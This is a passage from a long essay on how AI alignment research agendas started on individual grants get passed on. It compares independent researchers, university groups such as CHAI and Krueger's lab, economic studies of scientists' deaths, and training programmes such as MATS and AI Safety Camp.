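The post's author disagreed and wanted most research to happen in organisations, where colleagues offer ideas and others can supply computers and handle administration. An organisation can also get to know a new researcher over months, whereas a funder with little time has to rely on credentials, previous work and references. Larsen partly agreed. Before recommending $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study the inner workings of a type of AI model for six months, he encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations, because he thought people were generally more productive there. He saw the grant as a good option if none of them hired Bloom.

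There is also a case for paying people before they have a project to propose. Someone who moves into alignment from another field may need a year or more of study before doing anything useful, and by then it may be hard to return to their old career. A funder who pays only for well-defined projects will find few people able to propose them. The fund, for example, described Shimi's grant as partly "to help transition from theoretical CS to AI research".

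This argument supports long commitments, but the fund mostly gave short ones. Andy Matuschak writes in *Shadows of the future, after Michael Nielsen* that scientists with about two years of funding may never fully commit to a new way of working, because they have to stay attractive to conventional funders. He mentions that Donald Braben tried to solve this by funding scientists for around ten years. A researcher who expects to need another job next year has a similar reason to write things that employers will like, and little reason to train somebody to continue the agenda.

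### Wentworth's account of working this way

Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before settling on alignment. He received his first grant about a year later. When he wrote his guide to independent research, which was online by November 2021, he was 29 and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. He had never been to graduate school. He set his own agenda and called the work "an awesome job".

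Wentworth uses "independent" for researchers who are self-employed and also decide for themselves which problems matter and how to attack them. This excludes self-employed people who follow a mentor's or an organisation's agenda, so Shimi, who had a weekly mentor, was less independent than Wentworth. Wentworth sees this freedom as the purpose of independent research, because alignment has no agreed methods and he thinks it needs people who are not committed to senior researchers' strategies.

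His advice to newcomers would tend to produce agendas that are hard to pass on. He tells them to use whatever combination of knowledge they have that others in the field lack, because otherwise they will probably have the same ideas as everybody else. He draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. A successor would not need all of that, but the more an agenda depends on an unusual education, the fewer people can continue it.

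However, he also says that because the field has no shared framework, independent researchers have to explain their methods and strategy at length, with plenty of examples and in terms that people with other backgrounds can follow. Otherwise they won't get useful comments or get paid. The grants therefore gave researchers a reason to write down what they were doing, which partly makes up for the absence of any duty to hand over their work. But a post written to convince readers that a strategy is good will probably leave out much of what a successor needs, such as the approaches that failed.

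Wentworth was one of the fund's most successful applicants, so his experience was probably better than most. He also wrote the guide to recruit people, and he disclosed that he knew some of the managers. The guide is good evidence of how the arrangement worked for someone suited to it.

### How the early grants turned out

The best independent check on the fund's early grants is Sempere's review of those from November 2018 and April 2019. By the time he looked, the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each of them on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and he deliberately kept the searches short. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by how they compared with expectations:

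| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. He found it disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks. In his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received about 41% of the money. Those 11 are 65% of the 17 grants he could judge. The true rate depends on the other six, which were larger on average. He first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

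The grants Sempere rated cover much more than alignment research. He rated one grant as more successful than expected for Robert Miles's videos, whose average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. He rated each grant alone, using public information. He published his reasoning for only two, because he did not want to embarrass people who had taken a risk that failed. So outsiders cannot check most of the ratings or work out a separate success rate for research.

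He noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do much better. He suggested that people typically pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it, and get paid for it later. If so, some agendas already depended on one person before any funder was involved, and the grant let that continue.

The ratings measure what grantees produced. A researcher who wrote three excellent papers and then left the subject, with nobody to continue the work, would count as a success. Another who published little but taught the work to two colleagues would probably look like a failure or fall into the group with very little information. Sempere did not set out to study whether anyone continued the work, and a quick search for the grantee's name would seldom reveal it.

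## How a university group passes on a line of research

Adam Shimi had $60,000, one year and an hour a week with a mentor. A doctoral student in a university group gets several years, a supervisor who knows the subject and fellow students working on related problems. The university also requires the student to write up the work for people who took no part in it. Under these conditions, a professor's agenda can spread to other people without anyone planning a succession.

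### From the grant to the graduates

The professor, as PI, first wins a grant that lasts long enough to train somebody. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, runs for three to five years, according to Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*. Most of the LTFF's stipends lasted three to twelve months. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years and an American one five or six, so a grant as long as the NIH's covers most of a doctorate and gives the PI time to apply for the next grant.

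The LTFF granted $250,000 for Amon Elders's doctorate. Spread over four or five years, that is $50,000 to $62,500 a year, about the same yearly rate as the fund paid Shimi, but a doctoral student also has a supervisor, whose salary the university normally covers.

The students bear some of the cost themselves, since the average stipend for a doctorate in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. But Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that "Academia is not hurting for students".

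Each student then takes one part of the agenda as a thesis topic. Suppose a PI admits one student a year and each takes four years. After ten years, seven students have finished and three are still working, and every newcomer after the third has had three older students to learn from. Real groups are less regular, because students drop out and grants arrive late. But an independent researcher could spend the same ten years on successive stipends without training anybody.

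To get the degree, a student must write a thesis that satisfies examiners from outside the group, which means explaining the background, methods and results at greater length than a paper allows. This is close to what a successor would need. The LTFF's grantees had to give the fund only a progress report.

Some of what a group knows never appears in its theses. Azoulay and colleagues note that techniques are often not fully written down until long after their discovery, and that researchers learn them inside close teams. A new student learns them by working next to a more senior one. Mentorship programmes offer this kind of learning for a much shorter time.

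Code is easier to pass on. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley maintains "imitation", a library of ready-made programs for training AI systems to copy demonstrations. Its 2022 paper has ten authors, with Adam Gleave first and Stuart Russell, the centre's founder, last. When Gleave finished his doctorate soon afterwards, up to nine other people knew how the code worked.

Finally, the graduates leave and may take the agenda with them. Four of the centre's students completed doctorates in the year to April 2023 (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, Paria Rashidinejad took a postdoctoral post at Berkeley, and Gleave went to FAR.AI, a new nonprofit for AI safety research that he had founded. Of the four, Bajcsy has the job that most clearly allows her to pass the agenda on to doctoral students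 of her own.

None of the four had to continue Russell's agenda. A graduate who wants an academic post has a reason to differ from the supervisor, since hiring committees look for independent work. A group reliably produces people who could carry on the agenda, but some of them will prefer another subject.

### Papers that strangers can use

A group's graduates know its principal investigator, but its published papers can also bring in people who have never met anyone in the group. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to check a paper before accepting it. The paper has to define its terms, describe its methods and explain how it differs from earlier work. A doctoral student in another country can then cite it as the starting point of a thesis, and the examiners will know how much weight to give it.

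Papers of this kind have also carried forward work that began on individual grants. Four years after the LTFF paid Joar Skalse to learn machine learning, he was first author of a conference paper on how much a system can work out about somebody's goals from different kinds of data. Russell and Gleave were among his co-authors. Rubi Hudson's work on AI predictors lost its heading in Arb Research's catalogue, but Hudson is one of four authors of a 2023 conference paper on rewarding honest forecasts, which Russell lists among the publications of the centre's graduate students. Others working on that problem can now find the paper and build on it, even if Hudson stops working on it.

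Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead of writing conference papers, and some academics think this makes their work harder for others to continue. One is David Krueger, the professor whose Cambridge group the LTFF funded. According to Transformer's summary, in 2023 he listed the reasons that researchers outside universities had given him for not writing conference papers. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, were too busy, and did not want to. The first reason matters most here, because a researcher who writes only for current colleagues is unlikely to find a successor anywhere else.

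Ideas also fail to travel in the other direction. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, have complained about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. They say the newcomers seldom engage with mainstream academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. Krueger has also written that some established academics read unsupported claims on LessWrong and concluded that its users were overconfident beginners, which makes these academics unlikely to look there for a thesis topic. A professor who wants to join the Alignment Forum must first earn the trust of its existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough.

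The forums have advantages for a successor too. A post appears at once, anyone can read it free, and the comments often contain the objections a newcomer would raise. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Peer review in machine learning is also in poor shape. Overworked reviewers have handed papers to ChatGPT, and ICML, one of the main conferences, has had to condemn the practice. Most machine learning researchers put their papers online before any review, so colleagues have usually seen the important ones by the time a conference publishes them.

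Forum posts sometimes reach people in universities. John Wentworth published his work on natural abstractions mostly in posts, and in 2023 three people summarised and criticised it. Two of them were Lawrence Chan, who appears among the Berkeley centre's graduate students that year, and Erik Jenner, a co-author of the centre's code library. Both were already close to the alignment community, though, so they are not a good test of whether a stranger would have found the work.

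Krueger's complaint is strongest for experimental work, where thousands of academics could use the results if they came across them. It is weaker for a theory like Vanessa Kosoy's, because few reviewers could judge a submission and a long post with examples may help a successor more than a short paper. Krueger has a stake in this, as a professor whose career depends on academic publishing, but he has also worked among the people he criticises. Researchers could meet most of his objection by writing up each result twice, as a post and as a paper, though this would take more of their time.

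### What happens when the leader dies

A university group depends on its PI at every stage, from winning a grant to graduating students. To measure this dependence, economists have studied what happens to colleagues after a professor dies suddenly. A sudden death is unrelated to how promising the research was, so any change among the colleagues afterwards probably comes from the loss itself. A decline after a resignation would prove little, since the professor may have left because the research was going badly.

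Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang published their study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010. Two later studies used similar methods. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole subfields, and *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) looked at patent holders.

| Study | Deaths | Followed afterwards | Change |
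|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues, on co-authors | 112 eminent life scientists | 5,267 co-authors | Publications, adjusted for quality, fell 5–8% |
| Azoulay and colleagues, on subfields | 452 eminent life scientists | 3,076 subfields | Collaborators' papers fell 20.7%; other people's rose 8.6% |
| Jaravel and colleagues | 4,714 inventors aged 60 or under | 14,150 co-inventors | After eight years, patents weighted by citations fell 15% and total earnings 4% |

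For the study of co-authors, the economists began with 10,349 leading life scientists and found 248 who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or under and still doing research. They dropped 136 whose deaths their colleagues could have anticipated. They then matched each co-author with somebody of similar career age and output who had worked with a leading scientist who was still alive. They gave more weight to publications in highly cited journals.

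The decline became statistically significant three to four years after the death, and the co-authors did not recover during the period studied. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it takes time to use up a scientist's last ideas, and that the loss may not affect the co-authors until the next grant application.

The loss of the dead scientist's skills on shared projects explains little of this, because the co-authors had last published with the scientist nine years earlier on average. Co-authors at the same university suffered no more than those elsewhere, and the scientist's connections to NIH funding panels made no detectable difference. Similarity of subject mattered more, and the estimated fall was 12.2% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the scientist's. The economists concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive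 Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, later measured closeness from publications and citations and also found that high-quality output fell significantly only among intellectually close collaborators.

About 8% of the co-authors had trained under the scientist who died, and their output fell no more than that of the other co-authors. This supports the idea that graduates can carry on a line of work without the PI. But everyone in the sample was already a faculty member, so the result doesn't cover students whose supervisor dies halfway through the doctorate, who are probably hit hardest.

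A fall of 5 to 8% is also much smaller than the loss to an agenda that depends on one person would be. The co-authors were established researchers with their own laboratories, and most of their work had never depended on one colleague.

The study of subfields shows who does the work after a scientist dies. The economists took papers from the five years before the death on which the scientist was last author, normally the PI's position in the life sciences. A PubMed program then found other papers closely related to each one, and each cluster counted as a subfield. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones around living scientists, leaving the dead scientist's own papers out of the counts.

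Within five years, papers by people who had never worked with the scientist had made up for the decline in papers by collaborators. Most of these newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream problems but drew mainly on literature from outside it. The increase in their papers was largest among the most influential ones. By the study's estimates, the number that were among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%.

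A subject can do well after its leader dies even as work on the leader's own approach declines. A funder who wants a question answered has little reason to worry, since the newcomers may answer it better. A funder who thinks a particular approach is right has more reason to worry, because the collaborators, who were the most likely to continue it, published a fifth less.

Newcomers to these subfields could come from the more than 200,000 faculty members at American medical schools, and outsiders who entered also won more NIH grants there. A learning-theoretic agenda with three people on it has no such pool of qualified researchers in neighbouring fields. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results outside the life sciences, and they give pure mathematics, with its very small teams, as an example of a field that works differently. Theoretical alignment is much more like pure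 mathematics than medicine in this respect.

They also found signs that outsiders stay away from close-knit subfields. Among the subfields of the most cited scientists, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where researchers seldom collaborated in cliques and by about 7% where they often did. The gap was not statistically significant, and other differences between the subfields could explain it. Still, it fits the complaint about the forums, since outsiders may hesitate to enter a community that talks mostly to itself.

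Jaravel and colleagues studied ordinary inventors, so their results do not depend on fame. They combined American patent and tax records from 1996 to 2012. They matched each inventor who died with a living one born in the same year with the same number of patent applications, then compared the surviving co-inventors of each. The losses fell on direct co-inventors and were larger for those who had worked with the dead inventor a great deal. A death barely affected colleagues at the same firm who had not invented anything with the person, or the co-inventors of the person's co-inventors.

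The economists' data favoured the explanation that two inventors learn how to work together over several projects. If they had simply suited each other from the beginning, the value of the partnership would have stayed constant. If research works the same way, a successor has to arrive while the originator is still there, because a funder can't replace years of joint projects by hiring somebody clever afterwards.

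A PI who changes jobs can still answer questions, so these estimates probably overstate the damage from an ordinary departure. This would not apply to a PI who moves to a company that limits what its staff may publish, or who loses all interest in the subject.

### The Berkeley centre and its founder

The Center for Human-Compatible AI shows how far a group can reduce its dependence on one person. Russell founded it in 2016, and it has branches at Michigan and Cornell. CHAI (2022) describes its aim as turning AI research towards provably beneficial systems that people can still control when those systems match or exceed human decision-making.

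Russell's report for the following year says that the centre's student researchers published 32 papers in twelve months. It lists twelve separate publications under Russell's name, and he was first author of only one, an article on AI weapons. Of the nine conference papers listed under the graduate students, two name Russell and four name Anca Dragan, another Berkeley professor. Some author lists are shortened, so he may have contributed to more, but much of the work clearly goes on without him.

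The centre also works on much more than one agenda. It studies assistance games, in which an AI system has to learn what a person wants while helping them, as well as recommender systems, cooperation between several agents and attacks on AI systems. In the best-known project, the researchers beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that would not fool a human player. If Russell left, Berkeley would probably still have researchers working on most of these subjects. The claim that AI should be provably beneficial is more his own, and it could fade even if the centre kept publishing as many papers.

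Russell's role outside research would be hard to fill. In the same year he gave hundreds of talks and interviews and met officials or politicians from several countries. The centre relies on gifts from donors who share its aims, and it held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, with 51 people. Donors who gave because of Russell might not give to his successor, and doctoral students need several years of secure funding.

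The centre also has to replace the people who leave. Four students finished that year, while two new students, three postdocs and four affiliated professors joined. One year is too short to show a trend. These figures also don't settle Oliver Habryka's old worry about Rohin Shah's departure, because a count of papers would not show whether anyone had taken over Shah's work of explaining the field.

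### Krueger's group in Cambridge

David Krueger's group was much younger when it faced the same test. The LTFF awarded it the $200,000 for computing in February 2021. According to the ARM Fund's *David Krueger*, the same grantmakers' page about the award, the group had fewer than two graphics processors per member, none of them up to date. The grantmakers hoped that Krueger, as a professor with a laboratory, would train a steady stream of safety researchers, and that his group, one of Europe's first independent alignment groups, would raise the subject's standing there.

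Some of this happened. The ARM Fund credits the grant with supporting several publications that it calls pioneering, though it may be biased in judging its own grant. One of the group's papers from that period defined reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective while failing at what people intended. The paper appeared in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Russell lists it too, because Krueger was affiliated with the Berkeley centre, so the larger group in California already knew of work by the small group in Cambridge.

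In 2023 Krueger became a research director at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, and in 2024 he left Cambridge for the University of Montreal, where he had trained. In 2025 he received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, an award for researchers in Canada, and founded a nonprofit to organise the public against the risks of AI. His CIFAR profile describes education, outreach and advocacy as part of his work alongside technical research. Mila, the Quebec institute where he now works, lists a doctoral student with him.

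The group that the LTFF equipped thus lost its PI about three years after the award. A student who began a Cambridge doctorate in autumn 2021 would have been nearly finished when Krueger left, but one who began in 2023 would have had to change supervisors, be supervised from another continent, or change universities. Cambridge could have hired another alignment researcher to take over, but departments appoint people for many reasons, and a donor who gives $200,000 for computers has no say in the choice.

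Less is lost in a move of this kind than when an individual grant ends. Anyone can still use Krueger's papers, and his former students keep what they learned. He can also recruit new students, since his new university pays him a salary and lets him supervise. But the line of research went with him to Montreal, and since then he has divided his time between research and public campaigning. Cambridge made it possible to pass the work on, but how far it continues there depends on a handful of students.

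A university can also close a group while its leader is still in place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest risks to humanity, and he was still its director when the university closed it in April 2024.

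## How independent researchers train others

Independent researchers don't have to worry about a university closing, but they lack most of what Krueger and Russell used to train people. Only a university can award a doctorate, so a student who spent three years with an independent researcher would leave with papers at best. An individual grant also seldom provides a second salary, a shared office or enough years for a student to learn the work.

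Several programmes make up for part of this. They recruit the newcomers, sometimes pay them, and ask the researcher mainly for time.

### MATS, from application to extension

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that has paired newcomers with mentors since late 2021 and has offices in Berkeley and London. Its mentors include independent researchers as well as academics and company staff.

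Applicants to MATS first choose broad tracks, such as theory or experimental work. Those who pass then apply to streams. Each stream has one or more mentors and is organised around a research agenda. The streams rank the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and each successful applicant gets a single offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares this to applying to doctoral supervisors.

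About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 got offers, according to an unsigned analysis of its admissions. For the first time, MATS reviewed applications centrally before the streams saw them. On the experimental track, the scoring discounted applicants' research skills by 40% if their experience was far from the streams they wanted. This would count against applicants with the unusual backgrounds that John Wentworth recommends, although theoretical work like his belongs on a different track.

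The winter 2027 cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April. Fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least one hour a week, with messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and stalled projects. Fellows usually choose a project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

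MATS pays fellows a stipend of $1,600 a week and covers their housing, travel and weekday meals. The MATS announcement for this cohort also offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. Over 12 weeks, the stipend and the largest computing budget come to about $63,000, slightly more than Adam Shimi had for a whole year, and none of it comes out of the mentor's own grant.

Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers also assess their work from the main programme without knowing who produced it. About three quarters of fellows continue, and the extension accounts for roughly 60% of fellows' total time in the programme, according to MATS (2026). Fellows are supposed to work with considerable autonomy by then, so a mentor who wants to pass on an agenda has to do most of that work early.

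Fellows get no university affiliation, and MATS advises people who mainly want an academic credential to reconsider applying.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is cheaper and easier to enter. It runs online and part-time, so people can take part without leaving a job. Someone with a research idea applies to lead a project and writes a plan, which the organisers help improve. Newcomers then apply to join. The 11th edition ran from January to April 2026 and had 27 projects, whose members worked 10 hours a week and met weekly.

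Project leaders at AI Safety Camp have to put in at least 10 hours a week, according to an earlier call for leaders. They need some research experience but don't have to be well known, which suits independent researchers whom MATS would not consider as mentors. One organiser has described mainly checking that leaders have thought about AI risk and can explain how their project might reduce it. The drawback is that beginners may learn from someone with only slightly more experience.

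For its 12th edition, AI Safety Camp asked donors for $126,000 to cover organisers' salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. If the 12th edition has as many projects as the 11th, the $126,000 comes to about $4,700 per project. The organisers wanted another $54,000 to plan further ahead, partly to support agendas that researchers bring back to the camp repeatedly. A researcher who returned each year with their own agenda could meet a new team every time, and might find one person who wanted to keep working on it.

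Projects begun at the camp occasionally continue elsewhere. A former participant wrote that one was still going about two years later at Apollo Research, which had the staff to continue it.

### Company fellowships

Companies have started to train outsiders too. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support, mentoring by OpenAI staff and a place to work at Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit. Each must produce a substantial piece of work by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They cannot access OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

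OpenAI's fellowship does little to advance an independent researcher's agenda. The company lists the priority areas, supplies the mentors and prefers work with a strong empirical basis, so a fellow is unlikely to work on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics. The fellowship may also attract people who would otherwise have worked on a small agenda.

In December 2025, Anthropic and MATS fellows jointly tested whether AI agents could exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. A project like this uses existing models and a published benchmark, so another team could continue it without much help.

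### How much contact each route gives

MATS promises at least one hour a week with a mentor. The estimates below also assume one hour a week for the other routes, over 45 weeks a year for a doctorate and 13 weeks for the camp.

| Route | Length | Hours with a supervisor | Who pays | What the student has at the end | Who chooses the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 4 years | 4 × 45 = 180 | University, PI's grants or a fellowship | A degree, a thesis and usually papers | Student and PI |
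| MATS, main programme | 12 weeks | 12 | MATS | A research plan and a presentation | Fellow and mentor |
| MATS with extension | 9 to 15 months | 12 + 26 = 38, up to 12 + 52 = 64 | MATS | Often a paper or post | Increasingly the fellow |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, part-time | 13 | Donors, for the organisers | A team project | Project leader |
| OpenAI fellowship | 21 weeks | 21 | OpenAI | A paper, benchmark or dataset | Fellow, within OpenAI's priorities |

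Shimi's weekly hour with Evan Hubinger would have come to about 52 hours over his year-long grant, four times what the main MATS programme guarantees and close to the total with the longest extension. MATS's advantage over an ordinary grant is therefore mostly that fellows share an office, meals and housing with others doing similar work.

Some mentors also give far more time than the minimum. Abram Demski, the only person Arb Research names for tiling agents, offers each fellow a one-hour individual meeting and a two-hour group meeting every week. That comes to 30 hours over the ten-week autumn 2026 programme. If he continued through a 12-month extension, the total would be 186 hours, about the same as the estimate for a doctorate.

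The Alignment Research Center also takes fellows, and estimates that they typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research, or about 100 hours over ten 40-hour weeks. A researcher who works alone cannot offer this, because the newcomer has only one person to learn from.

### Where the alumni went

MATS had trained more than 527 researchers by August 2026, when its home page reported that 80% of alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. The MATS announcement for summer 2026 gives the same figure, but only for people who finished before 2025, and adds that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. These percentages may be higher or lower for the most recent fellows.

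Among people who did the extension after the winter 2024 programme, 61% had full-time work on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some related work. A third were independent researchers, 22% were studying for a doctorate, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The percentages fit a group of only 18 people, so one person's outcome could change them noticeably.

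The third of participants who became independent researchers matter most here, because the programme gave them a mentor, colleagues and an office, and they then went back to conditions that make it hard to train anyone else.

An alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 replies, probably from the more successful and enthusiastic alumni. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the unsigned analysis, connections and credentials mattered more than skill, but skill comes first in its own table. Its employment figures are also too doubtful to use, since they put 94% of the latest cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe unless the categories overlap.

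Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* credits the camp's alumni with founding 10 organisations and getting 43 jobs in AI safety. Calculating a success rate would require the total number of participants, and the rate still would not show whether the alumni who got jobs continued what they worked on at the camp.

### An agenda or a general skill

*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* is the best account of what an originator taught. In it, a participant describes nearly every session of Wentworth's training in November and December 2022, which ran for six weeks with four online workshops a week, usually about an hour each. SERI MATS is the programme's earlier name.

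Most sessions taught ways of thinking useful for many agendas. In one, participants had to work out where a ball rolling off a ramp would land, ideally with a single test. In another, they read the abstracts of experimental papers and looked for ways the experiments might fail to measure what they were supposed to. They also spent a week learning and explaining a piece of mathematics just beyond their grasp. In a session in the fourth week, they tried to define a "boundary" between an agent and its surroundings, a concept Wentworth took from an essay by Andrew Critch.

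Wentworth's own research appeared only in places, and no session covered his theory of natural abstractions. In the first week, participants chose one of six programs to sketch for an imaginary computer of unlimited speed. One program would find human concepts inside a neural network, which is close to the purpose of natural abstractions. Another would work out a bacterium's goals from a low-level description of it. Wentworth had discussed agency in bacteria that year in an interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022).

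It was arguably reasonable to spend the fourth week practising how to turn intuitive concepts into exact mathematics, since natural abstractions consists largely of that work. A successor would need this skill more than a summary of Wentworth's results, which they could read. Similarly, the participant said that most of the value of the last week, when Wentworth gave feedback on people's plans, came from remarks of his that they happened to find interesting. The participant thought people could also get this by reading his posts.

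Twenty-four hours were not enough, though. The participant made little progress on the week of experiments and had no claim ready to prove in the session on conjectures. Wentworth replied that many exercises needed more time than he had given them, and that he had run the conjecture session badly because he hadn't made clear that a conjecture needs both assumptions and a conclusion.

Before MATS, Thomas Larsen was teaching himself Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He joined Wentworth's stream in summer 2022 and later Nate Soares's. He says the programme gave him a much deeper understanding of the problem, more than three times as fast as he would have gained it alone. He then worked at MIRI, founded an advocacy organisation and moved to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. The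 training seems to have worked very well, but it did not give Kosoy or Wentworth a successor.

MATS's *Winter 2024* lists a more specific result of Kosoy's mentoring, a paper that a fellow, Ali Cataltepe, wrote with Kosoy. Some algorithms learn about an environment by treating it as an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. They slow down as the number of states grows, and an environment that is simple to describe may need an enormous number of states. Cataltepe and Kosoy devised a mathematical language for building automata out of parts, in which complexity corresponds more closely to the length of the description, and proved some basic results about running time. How agents learn is the subject of Kosoy's agenda, so at least one fellow learned enough of the theory to help extend it. Because Kosoy was a co-author, the paper is weaker evidence that anyone could continue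 the agenda without Kosoy.

How the mentor and the fellow choose a topic affects what the mentor passes on. Demski starts from the current state of his research and the fellows' interests, and tries to agree on a topic with them by the second week. Lee Sharkey, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, wants projects to at least draw on a particular method, but refuses to assign a direction because he thinks people do better research when they care about the question. He is probably right, but a mentor who wants a successor then has to hope that a fellow happens to care about the mentor's question.

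Some fellows leave with a new agenda instead. Jesse Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training while he was in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. He helped organise two conferences, which led to an agenda called developmental interpretability. He now runs Timaeus, which has its own MATS stream, where two mentors teach newcomers the underlying mathematics. Joseph Bloom, a former LTFF grantee, went through the programme under Neel Nanda and now heads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. He has also mentored on another programme.

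MATS reported that its winter 2023–24 fellows named mentorship, collaborators, grant writing and experience with a specific agenda among the obstacles that had shrunk most by the end of the program. So fellows learn particular agendas as well as general skills. Funding had become a bigger obstacle, which makes it less likely that they could keep working on what they had learned.

### Working alone

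People who have tried independent research often describe the same problems. One researcher in London, a few months into working alone, found it hard to develop research skills without feedback from more experienced people. Slow progress also made it difficult to know whether to continue with an idea or try another. Another independent researcher thought working in a group would be much more effective, if only because others could share the routine coding and point out mistakes. The founder of a new safety organisation argued in 2023 that independent research was a temporary solution for a small number of people, since hardly anyone with a family or an established career would accept the risk.

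These complaints come from people who chose to write about their difficulties on a forum, and some of them were looking for jobs at the time. Wentworth enjoys working this way and thinks the freedom is the point. Others answer that new fields have often depended on people without supervisors, and one cited Einstein's 1905 work. They add that most independent researchers, like most academics, will produce nothing useful, but that a few who find a new way to frame the problem could justify the rest.

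Einstein's example is not much help to someone deciding whether to apply for a grant. The replies are mostly about whether one person can have good ideas alone, and do not cover how someone else would learn them. Wentworth is less isolated than his job title suggests, since he has taught several cohorts and writes papers with David Lorell.

One of the most discouraged accounts came from a former data scientist who had led a team and spent large sums on training models. After about a year and a half of full-time alignment research, helped by a small LTFF grant, many organisations had rejected him and he was "sick of trying to work entirely on my own with no colleagues". He had enough ideas for a handful of employees and had applied for another grant without enthusiasm. He later added a note saying that he had found a good position through the post.

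## What became of agendas that began on individual grants

An individual grant usually runs out within a year or two, so a researcher who starts an agenda on one soon has to find more funding, find an employer or stop. Alignment grantees have done all three. A few were still working on their original question in 2026, though usually with a different kind of funding.

### Byrnes and brain-like AGI safety

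Steven Byrnes was working as a physicist in Boston when he began studying AI safety in 2019. For two years he wrote about it in his spare time around his job and children. In March 2021 he announced that a sponsor had, "out of the blue", given him enough money to work on it full time for a year. He thanked Beth Barnes, the OpenAI researcher who worked on debate, and CEA's donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them directs the whole pot. Byrnes writes in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* that the money lasted until August 2022, about six months longer than he had announced. Neither that account nor the announcement gives the amount.

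Byrnes believes that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that somebody will eventually figure out how it works or invent something similar. Such an AI would learn from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the system as good or bad. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make a very capable system want what people want. Byrnes studies innate human drives such as compassion because they do at least part of this job in people.

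He wrote most of what a newcomer would need while he was on the grant. He published the fifteen posts of his introduction between January and May 2022. That August the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, began paying him. It has now supported him for four years, almost three times as long as the grant did, and he still chooses his own problems.

*My AGI safety research* describes two possible plans that Byrnes had by the end of 2025 for aligning a brain-like AI. Developers could give the system particular desires, such as wanting to follow the law, and hope that these survive as it learns. Or they could put human social instincts, or something like them, into its reward function. Byrnes thought both plans had severe problems that might have no solution. The desires may change their meaning when the system meets ideas and options it had never considered. Human instincts may produce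 decent behaviour only in beings that think at human speed and live among others of roughly equal power, and he doubted that anyone could build an AI under those conditions. He had no better plan, and he compared the year's work to wading through mud.

Byrnes's coworker Seth Herd found a mistake in a draft of two posts on social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote both. Byrnes also thanks six collaborators and test-readers by name. Finding an error that serious takes a good understanding of the work, so Herd is a more plausible successor than the 2025 catalogue suggests by naming only Byrnes. But commenting on drafts is a much smaller commitment than deciding what to work on for years.

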